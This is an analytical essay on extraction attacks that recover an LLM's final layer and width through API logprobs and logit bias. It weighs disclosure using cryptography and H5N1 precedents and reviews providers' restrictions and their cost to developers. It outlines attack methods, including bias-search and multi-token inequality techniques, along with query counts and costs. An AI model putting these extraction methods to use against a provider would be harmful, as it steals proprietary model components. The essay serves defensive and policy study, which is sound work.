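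The consequences of a mistake are different too. Warren could justify stopping the article on a small chance that it would help, because he feared the death of millions. A competitor that learns a chatbot's width may at worst offer a better product at a lower price. To apply his reasoning to AI, someone would have to argue that a particular model is dangerous and that the disclosed detail helps others reproduce the dangerous ability. That argument may work for a method that makes a model much better at breaking into computer networks, but it is hard to see how it could work for a width alone.

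AI also has no material as hard to obtain as plutonium. Countries that wanted a bomb generally had to build their own plants, which took years and was hard to hide. AI developers can buy chips or rent them by the hour, although the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. A company with enough money could therefore act on a leaked fact within weeks, which makes the fact more useful than a similar one was to the Soviet Union in 1945. But a company with access to chips also has less need for many leaks. If it wonders whether 4,096 is a good width for its next small model, it can train a few versions and compare them.

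## Partial disclosure in cryptography and pathogen research

Nuclear secrecy started from the assumption that a weapon's design should stay hidden. Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent will learn a cipher's design, and try to keep only a short key secret. In 2011 an American advisory board proposed publishing the results of two influenza papers but withholding the methods.

### What the key of a language model would be

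The cryptographers' rule comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands," in the English translation given by *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*. Another is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it at will. The modern form of Kerckhoffs's principle is that a system should stay secure when an opponent knows everything about it except the key.

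A secret width makes a poor key because the provider can't change it without training a new model, and because it has too few plausible values. A rival who assumes that the width is a multiple of 128 between 2,048 and 12,288 has only 81 values to try. The Data Encryption Standard, a cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possibilities. Unlike a cipher's key, which lets an opponent read the messages, a correctly guessed width doesn't give a rival access to anything.

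The weights are more like the message that a cipher protects than like a key. Nobody could guess them, as with a key, but they are valuable in themselves and a provider can't replace them at will. The keys are then the passwords and encryption keys that guard the weights file. On this reading, Kerckhoffs's principle implies that a provider should protect its weights in a way that would still work if everyone knew the model's architecture. That protection shouldn't depend on hiding a number that anyone could once measure for $800.

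Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't imply that a provider should publish its model's width. Kerckhoffs wanted to stop an enemy from reading messages, and he didn't claim that an army loses nothing when the enemy copies a good cipher. A company can likewise have commercial reasons to hide how a secure system works.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows what happens when a designer publishes a design but withholds the reasons for it. In the early 1970s a banking customer asked IBM for a way to encrypt the data that cash machines exchange with a central computer. The US government adopted IBM's cipher as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm.

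DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. In every round, eight substitution tables (S-boxes) each replace six bits with four. The tables were public, but IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes for the US government, had given IBM technical advice, and many people suspected that the tables contained a "trap door," a hidden weakness that would let someone who knew about it read the messages.

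Other outsiders worked out several of the design rules from the tables. One was that changing a single input bit of an S-box must always change at least two output bits. A reader could check this against the published tables without learning which attack it was supposed to stop.

The attack was differential cryptanalysis, in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes message bits with key bits using an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose part of one message is 1100, the same part of the other is 1010, and the key bits are 0111. The mixed values are 1011 and 1101. The attacker can't see either of them, but they differ in the same two places as the original messages, because the key cancels out:

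$$(a \oplus k) \oplus (b \oplus k) = a \oplus b$$

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. Some output differences are more common than others, so the attacker can predict a likely pattern of differences through the rounds, look for pairs of messages that fit it, and use them to work out bits of the key. The chance that a pair fits is roughly the product of the chances at every S-box where the two messages differ. With ten such S-boxes and a one in four chance at each, fewer than one pair in a million would fit. Under IBM's rules, no output difference could have more than a one in four chance for any nonzero input difference, and every pattern had to involve many S-boxes.

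Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the other IBM designers had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. Some of the ideas first appeared in public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a different cipher. Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it, and Sean Murphy published the method in 1990. Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, reported that they could break an eight-round version in a few minutes on a personal computer. They estimated that to break the full 16 rounds, an attacker would need a machine holding the secret key to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

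According to Coppersmith, IBM withheld its reasons after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, which works against many ciphers, and so weakened the country's "competitive advantage" in cryptography. He attributed the secrecy to "the hidden strengths of the algorithm, not hidden weaknesses." He was defending S-boxes he had helped design, but anyone can check his rules against the tables. The difficulty of attacking the full cipher also supports his account, though it can't rule out some other weakness.

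DES therefore followed Kerckhoffs's principle, since its security did not depend on hiding the rules. The secrecy protected an advantage over other countries, much as a company's secrecy protects its lead over competitors. Nobody published the attack for about 16 years, although the tables were public for most of that time. Foreign agencies may have discovered it earlier and kept quiet, so nobody outside them can say how much of the advantage survived.

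The case suggests that a rival can have a design and still miss the best idea behind it. A recovered final layer is much less than a complete design, and it contains no record of the experiments that led a provider to choose its width. But a reader who already knew about differential cryptanalysis would have learned more from the tables, because they could have recognized the defense and concluded that IBM knew about the attack too. For the same reason, an experienced laboratory would probably learn more from a fragment of a model than a beginner would.

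### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human influenza. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts, to review the papers before publication.

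The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (December 20, 2011), the government was also working on secure access for scientists with a legitimate need for the details. The advice was not binding, and the journals replied cautiously because they wanted to see how such access would work.

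Paul Keim, the board's chair, did not expect the details to stay secret forever, and pointed out in CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) that the details of nuclear bombs had also got out. He hoped a delay would give vaccine and drug developers a head start. The board members agreed that the main conclusion had to be published, because it would warn the world that the virus could become more transmissible.

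But anyone who read the conclusion, including a would-be attacker, would learn that an attempt could succeed. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, a 2023 article, argues that only an experiment could establish with certainty that the virus could spread between mammals. emptywheel's *Science Wins Out*, a blog post, argued that press reports had already confirmed that a basic approach worked, so withholding the exact mutations should make no difference. This probably goes too far, since the Soviet bomb team knew that a bomb was possible and still had years of work to do. A better objection is that the board could not issue its warning without also revealing the fact most encouraging to an attacker, that success was possible.

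According to CIDRAP News' *Virus in one controversial H5N1 study wasn't lethal* (2012), Kawaoka also argued that redaction would fail because enough information was already public for someone to make a transmissible virus, and that omitting the details would mainly obstruct legitimate scientists. He had an interest in publishing his own paper, but his point about legitimate scientists proved important.

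In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. UN News' *Experts decide to delay publication of flu virus research after UN-organized talks* (2012) reports their consensus that delaying the full papers would benefit public health more than quickly publishing parts of them. A *Nature* editorial quoted by KFF, a health policy organization, said the board's security objections "seem too general and hypothetical" to justify obstructing publication. Pozen had criticized the government's use of the mosaic theory on similar grounds.

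The board reversed its position in March. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says the members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's after further revision. By then, one of the researchers had clarified that his virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air, and the board had discussed how the list of mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains.

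The government had also failed to find a way to give the details only to people who would use them for public health. In *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), board member Ken Berns says this was part of the reason for the reversal, because "no agency was willing to take it on." *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2.

The reversal is weak evidence that withholding methods can't work. The board changed its mind partly because the virus seemed less dangerous, and it never got to try the access system. The case does show that a redaction does more harm when many outsiders need the missing part. OpenAI can withhold the width of gpt-3.5-turbo more easily, since no health agency needs it to protect the public. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes how American policy later concentrated on reviewing dangerous experiments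 before the government funds them, and so before there are results to withhold.

### Whether publishing the attack harmed security

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives a general account of when publication does harm. It compares how much a publication helps people who want to misuse a technology with how much it helps people who want to prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language models for fear of misuse.

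An attacker gains little from a publication if they would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and resources to use it. Attackers gain most in a "Goldilocks zone," where they can apply the knowledge but not discover it. Defenders gain most when they did not already know about the problem, a good fix exists, and they can spread that fix easily.

Software flaws often meet these conditions, since a company can write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a 2003 publication that showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the locks. Many misuses of AI are also hard to fix. For example, criminals who fake an executive's voice on the telephone exploit the way people recognize each other, which can't be patched. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing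 AI research will increase misuse more often than publishing software flaws does.

The method for recovering a final layer is more like a software flaw than a faked voice, because a provider can block it centrally by changing its API. Google and OpenAI did so before Carlini and colleagues published. The mathematics was also simple enough for an attacker to rediscover. By Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning, publication probably helped defenders more than attackers, because every other provider learned of a problem it could fix.

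However, they reject the excuse that another research group would soon have published the same thing, and want researchers to ask which decision the whole field should make. Finlayson and colleagues' independent discovery therefore justifies publication only to the extent that it suggests attackers could have found the method too.

The balance of harm and benefit is different for the recovered numbers. OpenAI already knew the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, so publishing it would not have helped the company defend anything, and a later change to the API could not have undone the disclosure. The harm would probably have been tiny, but withholding the number was still reasonable because publishing it had almost no defensive benefit.

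The width may even have become slightly more valuable after OpenAI's fix. Before March 2024, nearly any laboratory that could train a model of that size could also afford to measure the width, so hardly any needed it published. Afterwards, these laboratories would have learned something from publication that they could no longer measure as easily.

The final layer could help an attacker more than the width, but it falls well short of the standard the NSABB proposed in its 2012 report for restricting research on H5N1. The board listed four warning signs: substantial harm, a near-term risk, a lack of countermeasures, and misuse that requires little further information and only readily available skills. A stolen final layer doesn't meet the fourth, because an attacker would still need all the other layers to misuse it.

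### Loss of commercial advantage

Shevlane and Dafoe consider only misuse, so their attackers do not include a competitor that uses a model's leaked width to set a better price. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is more relevant to competitors. In it, Bostrom argues that a developer can be more or less open about each of several things, such as code, data, safety techniques and capabilities.

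Bostrom argues that if developers shared their algorithms and code, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would then be close to the front, and the leader would find it harder to pause for safety work. He gives the example of a safety measure that takes six months after the rest of a system is ready. A leader seven months ahead could finish it in time, but if a leak saved its nearest rival two months, the lead would shrink to five months and the leader would have to choose between finishing the safety measure and staying ahead.

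A stolen training method might have an effect of that size. A leaked width would at most spare the rival a few tests of different model shapes. If this saved the rival a week, the leader in the example would still be more than six months ahead.

Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to help governments and the public prepare, but thinks it may also intensify the race. OpenAI was open about capabilities in this sense when it announced o1, giving the results but few details of the method. The H5N1 board had proposed a similar split between results and method. In both cases, the published result could encourage others to look for the method.

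He leaves aside how openness tactically helps or hurts particular developers, but the economic research he discusses is relevant to that question. Companies invest in new ideas partly because they expect to profit from having them first. Secrecy is only one source of that profit. Copying takes time even when an idea is public, and a company can also benefit from owning something the idea makes more valuable, such as a large computing cluster. Free access also lets more people use an idea once it exists.

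If a competitor works out from a leaked width that OpenAI has a large profit margin, it may charge less than OpenAI, which would reduce OpenAI's revenue but save customers money. Leaks would do wider harm if they were so common and informative that companies stopped investing in research, but a single leaked width is very unlikely to have that effect. Commercial loss becomes a security problem more directly when a leak takes away time that a leading developer would have spent making a dangerous model safe. To do that, the leak would have to save a rival months of work.

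## How API providers restrict log-probabilities

Google and OpenAI restricted their APIs within about three months of learning of the layer-stealing attack, although knowing a model's width is probably worth little to most rivals. Many customers had been using logprobs and logit bias for ordinary work, so the restrictions are worthwhile only if they hinder attackers enough to outweigh what these customers lost.

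### Changes in 2023 and 2024

In September 2023, OpenAI's completion models returned up to five alternatives for each token, with their log-probabilities, or logprobs (Willison, *LLM 0.11*, 2023). OpenAI had also offered a setting called echo, which repeated the prompt in the output. Customers who combined echo with logprobs got logprobs for the prompt's own tokens. Researchers could use this to measure how predictable a model found any text, and an attacker could have used it to collect logprobs at every position of a long prompt in a single request. In 2023 OpenAI stopped letting customers combine the two, though each still worked alone. Carlini and colleagues cite this change as a precedent for their own proposals but do not give OpenAI's reason for it.

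OpenAI then made logprobs more widely available by adding them to its chat API on December 15, 2023, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Carlini and colleagues reported their attack the same month.

On March 3, 2024, OpenAI separated logprobs from logit bias. A customer reported in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs the API returned. Neither OpenAI's changelog nor its help page on logit bias mentions the change.

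In the earlier toy model with logits of 1, 2 and −1, a customer who added a bias of +4 to the third token used to see logprobs of −0.41 for that token and −1.41 for the second. After a change like OpenAI's, the model still writes the third token about two thirds of the time, but the API returns the logprobs without the bias, which are −0.35 for the second token and −1.35 for the first.

This could have let a customer use the bias to force the model to write a rare token, then read that token's unaltered logprob, which would reveal one logit per query. A user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI masks the probability of any chosen token that is not among the 20 most likely. Such masking would prevent this extraction, but OpenAI has not confirmed it in the thread.

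Google had made a similar change shortly before. Carlini and colleagues say these fixes make the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic had left out logit bias and had nothing to fix, but they do not say whether it had done so for security reasons.

### What customers can get in 2026

OpenAI's API still offers logprobs for some models, and its technical reference lists them as an optional output. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a customer gives a working request for 20 alternatives per token from gpt-4.1-nano, which does not write out reasoning before it answers.

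Reasoning models are more restricted. The thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." Customers could still get some logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by switching reasoning off, although requests for two or more alternatives sometimes caused a server error. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support logprobs, and customers can't adjust its temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are.

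Jiri_Podivin reported in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs. A reply on Google's forum confirmed that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface, but did not cover Google's own interface. The word "yet" suggests that the feature was unfinished rather than withheld for security.

| Model | Access to logprobs | Reason given |
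|---|---|---|
| OpenAI gpt-4.1-nano | Up to 20 alternatives per token | Not applicable |
| OpenAI gpt-5-mini | None | It is a reasoning model |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 | Some, with reasoning off | None for the errors |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | None | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI-compatible interface | None at the time of the reply | Not yet supported |
| Anthropic's Claude models, March 2024 | No logit bias, so the attack did not work | None |

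"It is a reasoning model" identifies which models the restriction covers but does not explain why they are restricted. One possible reason is that logprobs would be a poor measure of a reasoning model's confidence. The model has usually settled on an answer before it starts writing it, so the answer's first token may get a probability near 100 percent even when the reasoning was wrong. OpenAI may also want to make distillation harder. It has not given either reason in the changelog or the error message.

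### Removing logit bias or replacing it with a block-list

The simplest defense is to remove logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But developers use the setting to ban words, keep answers in a required format, and make a model behave as if it had been fine-tuned. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a recipe website that blocks the word "pot" for users who don't own one.

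Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a block-list, which lets customers ban tokens but not raise or lower their scores by a chosen amount. Customers could still ban words but would lose the finer control. The paper claims that this would prevent the attack, but that seems to depend on which logprobs the API returns. When a customer bans a token, the probabilities of all the others rise to fill the gap. If the most likely token has a logprob of $y$ before the ban and $y'$ after it, the banned token's probability was

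$$p = 1 - e^{\,y-y'}$$

In the toy model, banning the third token raises the second token's probability from 70.5 to 73.1 percent. Dividing 70.5 by 73.1 gives about 0.965, so the banned token had a probability of about 3.5 percent, which matches its actual value.

Carlini and colleagues derive a similar formula for an API that returns only the top logprob and only lets customers lower a token's logit by 1. It needs one query per logit but recovers only about 6 bits of precision, compared with 23 for their main method. Using a block-list to ban a very rare token barely changes the other tokens' probabilities, so this would probably also reveal rare tokens' logits imprecisely. A provider can remove the leak by reporting the logprobs from before the ban is applied.

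### Keeping logit bias and logprobs apart

Carlini and colleagues also proposed forbidding customers to use logprobs and logit bias in the same query. OpenAI's version is less strict because customers can still request both and lose only the ability to see how a bias changes the probabilities.

An attacker can then use the bias without the logprobs. At a temperature of zero, the model writes the token with the highest logit after any bias is added. In the toy model, it writes the second token when the third has a bias of 2.9 and the third when that bias is 3.1, so the third token's logit is about 3 lower than the second's. The attacker finds the bias at which the output switches by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The method is slow because each query shows only whether the bias was large enough.

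A faster method adjusts up to 300 tokens at once. The winning token's adjusted score must be at least as high as every other token's, so one answer gives the attacker hundreds of inequalities. By combining the inequalities from many queries, the attacker can narrow the possible values of all 300 logits together. Carlini and colleagues measured the following costs:

| Method | Logprobs needed | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
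|---|---|---|---|
| Compare four tokens with a reference token | Top 5 | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Lower one token's logit by 1 | Top 1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Halve the range for one token | None | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Adjust many tokens together (best version) | None | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding logprobs therefore raises the number of queries about fifteenfold. Attackers are unlikely to do much better than 3.7 queries per logit. Carlini and colleagues show that any method would need about 3 for the same precision if the logits are spread evenly over the range that the bias can cover, because the name of the winning token carries limited information.

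Finlayson and colleagues estimated that mapping the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $512 with logprobs and $16,384 without them. For the second figure, they assumed eight queries per token. This appears to be a mistake, because eight is the base-10 logarithm of the precision they wanted, and a search that halves the range each time needs about 27 queries. At their price per query, the search would cost about $54,000. A faster method by Carlini and colleagues would cost about $7,600, but with less precision than Finlayson and colleagues wanted.

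A company that trains large models could afford any of these amounts. Time may be the bigger obstacle, because the faster method would need about 1.5 billion queries, which would take nearly six months at 100 per second. With logprobs, it would take 12 days. Finding only the width requires the logits of slightly more than 4,096 tokens for each prompt, which would take about a week without logprobs. So if the provider allows that many queries, the restriction protects the final layer much better than the width. Carlini and colleagues tested how well these methods recover logits, but did not use them to measure a commercial model's width.

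Another weakness, which Finlayson and colleagues point out, is that once someone has mapped a model's output space, others can reuse the map to get later outputs much more cheaply, even without logprobs. A map made before March 2024 would have remained useful until OpenAI changed that model's final layer. For a new model, someone has to pay the higher price of mapping it first.

Carlini and colleagues mention other settings that may also leak information, such as temperature and a limit on how many tokens the model may choose from. Because GPT-6 Astra's temperature is fixed, attackers can't exploit that setting or run the zero-temperature search, whether or not OpenAI intended this.

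### Noise, rate limits and monitoring

A provider can also leave both settings in place and add random errors to the logits. The errors obscure the dependence among the logits that reveals the width, and Carlini and colleagues found that larger errors made the extracted layer less accurate. The provider has to add the same errors each time it receives the same prompt. Otherwise, a customer could send the prompt 100 times and average the results, which would cut the error to a tenth.

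Adding noise to the logits also gives honest customers less accurate results. An error of 0.1 in one logit changes the ratio between that token's probability and another's by about 10 percent, which could move a borderline answer across a developer's confidence threshold. Quantizing the model's weights does not replace deliberate noise. When Carlini and colleagues quantized the smallest LLaMA to 8 and 4 bits, their method found its width with the same number of queries as before.

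Rate limits work because an attacker needs thousands of logits for the same prompt, while most developers need only a few. If a provider allowed 400 biased queries per prompt and each revealed five logits, a customer could collect 2,000 logits, too few to measure a width of 4,096. The provider couldn't base the limit on the model's real width, because the limit would then reveal the width.

An attacker could get around a per-customer limit by opening several accounts. To prevent this, the provider would have to count queries for each prompt across all its customers. This creates a privacy risk. For example, a customer who reached the limit early could infer that somebody else had sent the same prompt.

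Monitoring restricts honest customers least, since the provider only has to block accounts that behave suspiciously. A customer who sends one prompt thousands of times with different biases should be easy to notice. But attackers can spread their queries over many accounts and mix them with ordinary ones. Carlini and colleagues also warn that researchers have often defeated earlier detection systems. Anthropic's distillation accusations involved some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which suggests that a determined company can obtain enough to make detection difficult.

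### Disguising or replacing the final layer

A provider can make a model look wider than it is by adding columns to the final layer and random numbers to the hidden vector. The added columns point in directions that the real columns don't use. The random numbers change the predictions very little, but they show up as additional directions when an attacker analyzes the outputs. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024.

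Disguising a model's width has almost no effect on customers, who keep both logprobs and logit bias. It can't make the model look narrower, so a rival that suspects the disguise still learns the model's maximum possible width. If that maximum is twice the real width, the rival could overestimate the size of a dense model by a factor of four. The disguise would probably not prevent someone from collecting full outputs cheaply, since the outputs would still have far fewer independent directions than the vocabulary has tokens.

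Changing the architecture is a more thorough defense. A provider could replace the final layer with two layers separated by a nonlinear function, and make the first layer's output larger than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the second layer would need more than 10 billion weights, which is more than the smallest LLaMA model has in total. The extra computation would presumably mean higher prices or slower answers for customers.

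Finlayson and colleagues suggest architectures that avoid the problem, including models that read and write individual bytes. A byte has only 256 possible values, so the model's width can easily exceed its vocabulary size, and an attacker then can't work out the width from the outputs. Such models also avoid some of the errors that come from splitting text into tokens. But few providers would train a new model just to hide its width.

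### What developers have lost

Developers often use logprobs as an easy measure of confidence. A company that sorts customer complaints, for example, might accept a label automatically when the model gives it a probability of 98 percent, but send the complaint to an employee when the probability is 60 percent. A customer in the thread about GPT-5 models had used logprobs to judge answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove this check when switching from GPT-4o to gpt-5-mini.

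Without log-probabilities, a developer can estimate a label's probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers. With 20 attempts, a label whose true probability is 70 percent will typically appear between 60 and 80 percent of the time. The developer pays for 20 answers and still gets a rougher estimate than a single log-probability would give. But repetition may be the better measure for a reasoning model, because the model can reason differently on each attempt.

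Classification is also harder when the API returns only the most likely tokens. In *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer wanted the probabilities of particular labels, such as "Arts" and "Sports." The API reports no value for a label outside the top 20, and spelling variants or pieces of words can take up places on the list. Before March 2024, the developer could have used logit bias to bring all the labels onto the list. Another user suggested comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), but the developer's task required token probabilities.

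OpenAI has introduced other features for some of the tasks that developers used logit bias for. In August 2024 it introduced Structured Outputs, which makes the model's answer follow a format the developer specifies. In October 2026 it released a Decisions API that turns text and images into typed answers. These features help developers get a valid label but do not necessarily indicate how confident the model is. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a customer reported that the API returned no logprobs with Structured Outputs turned on, so they had to choose between a reliable format and a confidence estimate.

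Some of the difficulties may be bugs rather than policy. A user in the thread on specific tokens found that logit bias had no effect if the request also set the temperature, and described this as a bug that OpenAI had not fixed despite several reports. If logit bias does fail this way, that would also block the zero-temperature search. Without an explanation from OpenAI, customers can't tell whether to wait for a fix or redesign their software.

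The loss of echo mainly affected evaluation. To test a model on a multiple-choice question, a researcher could put each possible answer into the prompt and compare their probabilities. This worked even if the model would never have written any of those answers. Without logprobs for the prompt, the researcher has to judge the model by the answer it writes, which depends on both its knowledge of the subject and its ability to follow instructions.

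### Detecting silent changes and substitutions

Logprobs also help customers check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Suppose an update lowers the probability of one token from 70.5 to 68 percent. A customer who sees only text would need roughly 5,000 answers from each version to have a good chance of noticing. A customer with logprobs would see the value fall from −0.35 to −0.39 and need only a few repeated queries to rule out small variations between the provider's machines as the cause.

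In February 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.2 was running about 40 percent faster and that the model and its weights had not changed. A customer who had saved log-probabilities in January could have compared them with new ones. But new software can slightly change the results of the same calculations, so a small difference would not have proved that OpenAI had altered the weights.

The space of a model's possible outputs is better evidence, because slight calculation errors barely affect it but retraining the final layer changes it. Finlayson and colleagues propose using this space as the model's signature. Two independently trained models are extremely unlikely to have the same output space, so an auditor can identify which of several models produced a full output, even without knowing the prompt.

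This could expose a company that sells access to an open model whose license forbids commercial use. A match is strong evidence of copying, even if the company has added a hidden prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the final layer. But the company could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly, so a mismatch does not rule out copying.

The same test could reveal that a reseller is supplying a cheaper model than it advertises, if the auditor has a trustworthy signature of the advertised model. The original provider could publish that signature, but this would also reveal the model's width, because the signature consists of as many independent outputs as the model has dimensions. If the provider padded the final layer, the signature would reveal only a maximum width.

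The restrictions of March 2024 made signatures much more expensive to collect. Customers who still get the top logprobs can make the simpler before-and-after comparison, but GPT-6 Astra's customers can't do even that, so they have to rely on tests of the text it generates or on OpenAI's announcements.

### Whether the restrictions are justified

The case for OpenAI's 2024 change holds even if the width is not very valuable. The company kept both settings and removed only an interaction between them that relatively few developers probably used. The change made extracting the final layer take about fifteen times as much work, and made it harder to collect full outputs for distillation or for reconstructing hidden prompts. Because a copied layer can't be retrieved, a provider has reason to restrict a setting first and restore it later if the threat turns out to be small.

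Researchers might also find a way to reach deeper layers. Before this attack, Carlini and colleagues had not expected to be able to steal any part of a production model. A company that spent tens of millions of dollars on training might reasonably give up a minor feature to reduce a small risk of losing much more.

Finlayson and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the ability to detect changes builds trust between providers and customers and makes providers more accountable, and that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. They therefore see no need for providers to change their APIs, and prefer to call the leak a feature.

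However, they demonstrated their auditing methods mainly on open models and did not show that customers were using these methods to hold OpenAI to account. The benefit lost to the restriction was therefore largely potential. Developers who lost confidence scores and label probabilities had a more immediate complaint.

Protecting the model's width doesn't require removing logprobs altogether. A hidden vector with 4,096 entries can generally produce any combination of 20 logits, so 20 unaltered logprobs per prompt don't reveal the dependence that the attack relies on. That dependence appears only when the customer can see more than 4,096 logits for the same prompt, which OpenAI had already made difficult in 2024 by separating the settings. If OpenAI withholds GPT-6 Astra's logprobs for security, it must be worried about another risk, most plausibly distillation. But rivals can already distill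 from text on a large scale, and the top few logprobs would save them only part of the cost.

For most developers, a reasonable compromise would be to return the top logprobs without letting a bias alter them, as OpenAI does with some of its models. A provider could also let each customer register a short list of label tokens and return their logprobs, however unlikely the tokens are. If the list had 100 tokens and the customer couldn't change it, that customer's results could not reveal a width above 100. An attacker would need more than 40 accounts with different lists to measure a width of 4,096, so the provider would still have to watch for accounts that sent the same prompts.

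Auditors need more than this, and a provider could give them full logprobs after checking who they are. OpenAI already runs similar programs for other purposes. Its Daybreak program gives approved security specialists access to models for finding and testing software flaws, and organizations can apply to use its Rosalind models for life sciences research. Approving a few auditors for logprobs should be simpler than approving people for powerful cyber tools, since the worst likely outcome is that one layer of the model leaks. The H5N1 advisory board's plan for restricted access failed partly because no government agency would run it, but an AI company would not need an agency to run its program.

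The main weakness of vetted access is that the provider chooses its own auditors and knows which accounts they use. It could give those accounts the advertised model and everyone else one that is cheaper to run. An auditor could check for this by comparing logprobs from the approved account with results that ordinary customers send in for the same prompts. The provider would have to let those customers see only the top few logprobs, which reveal nothing about the model's width.
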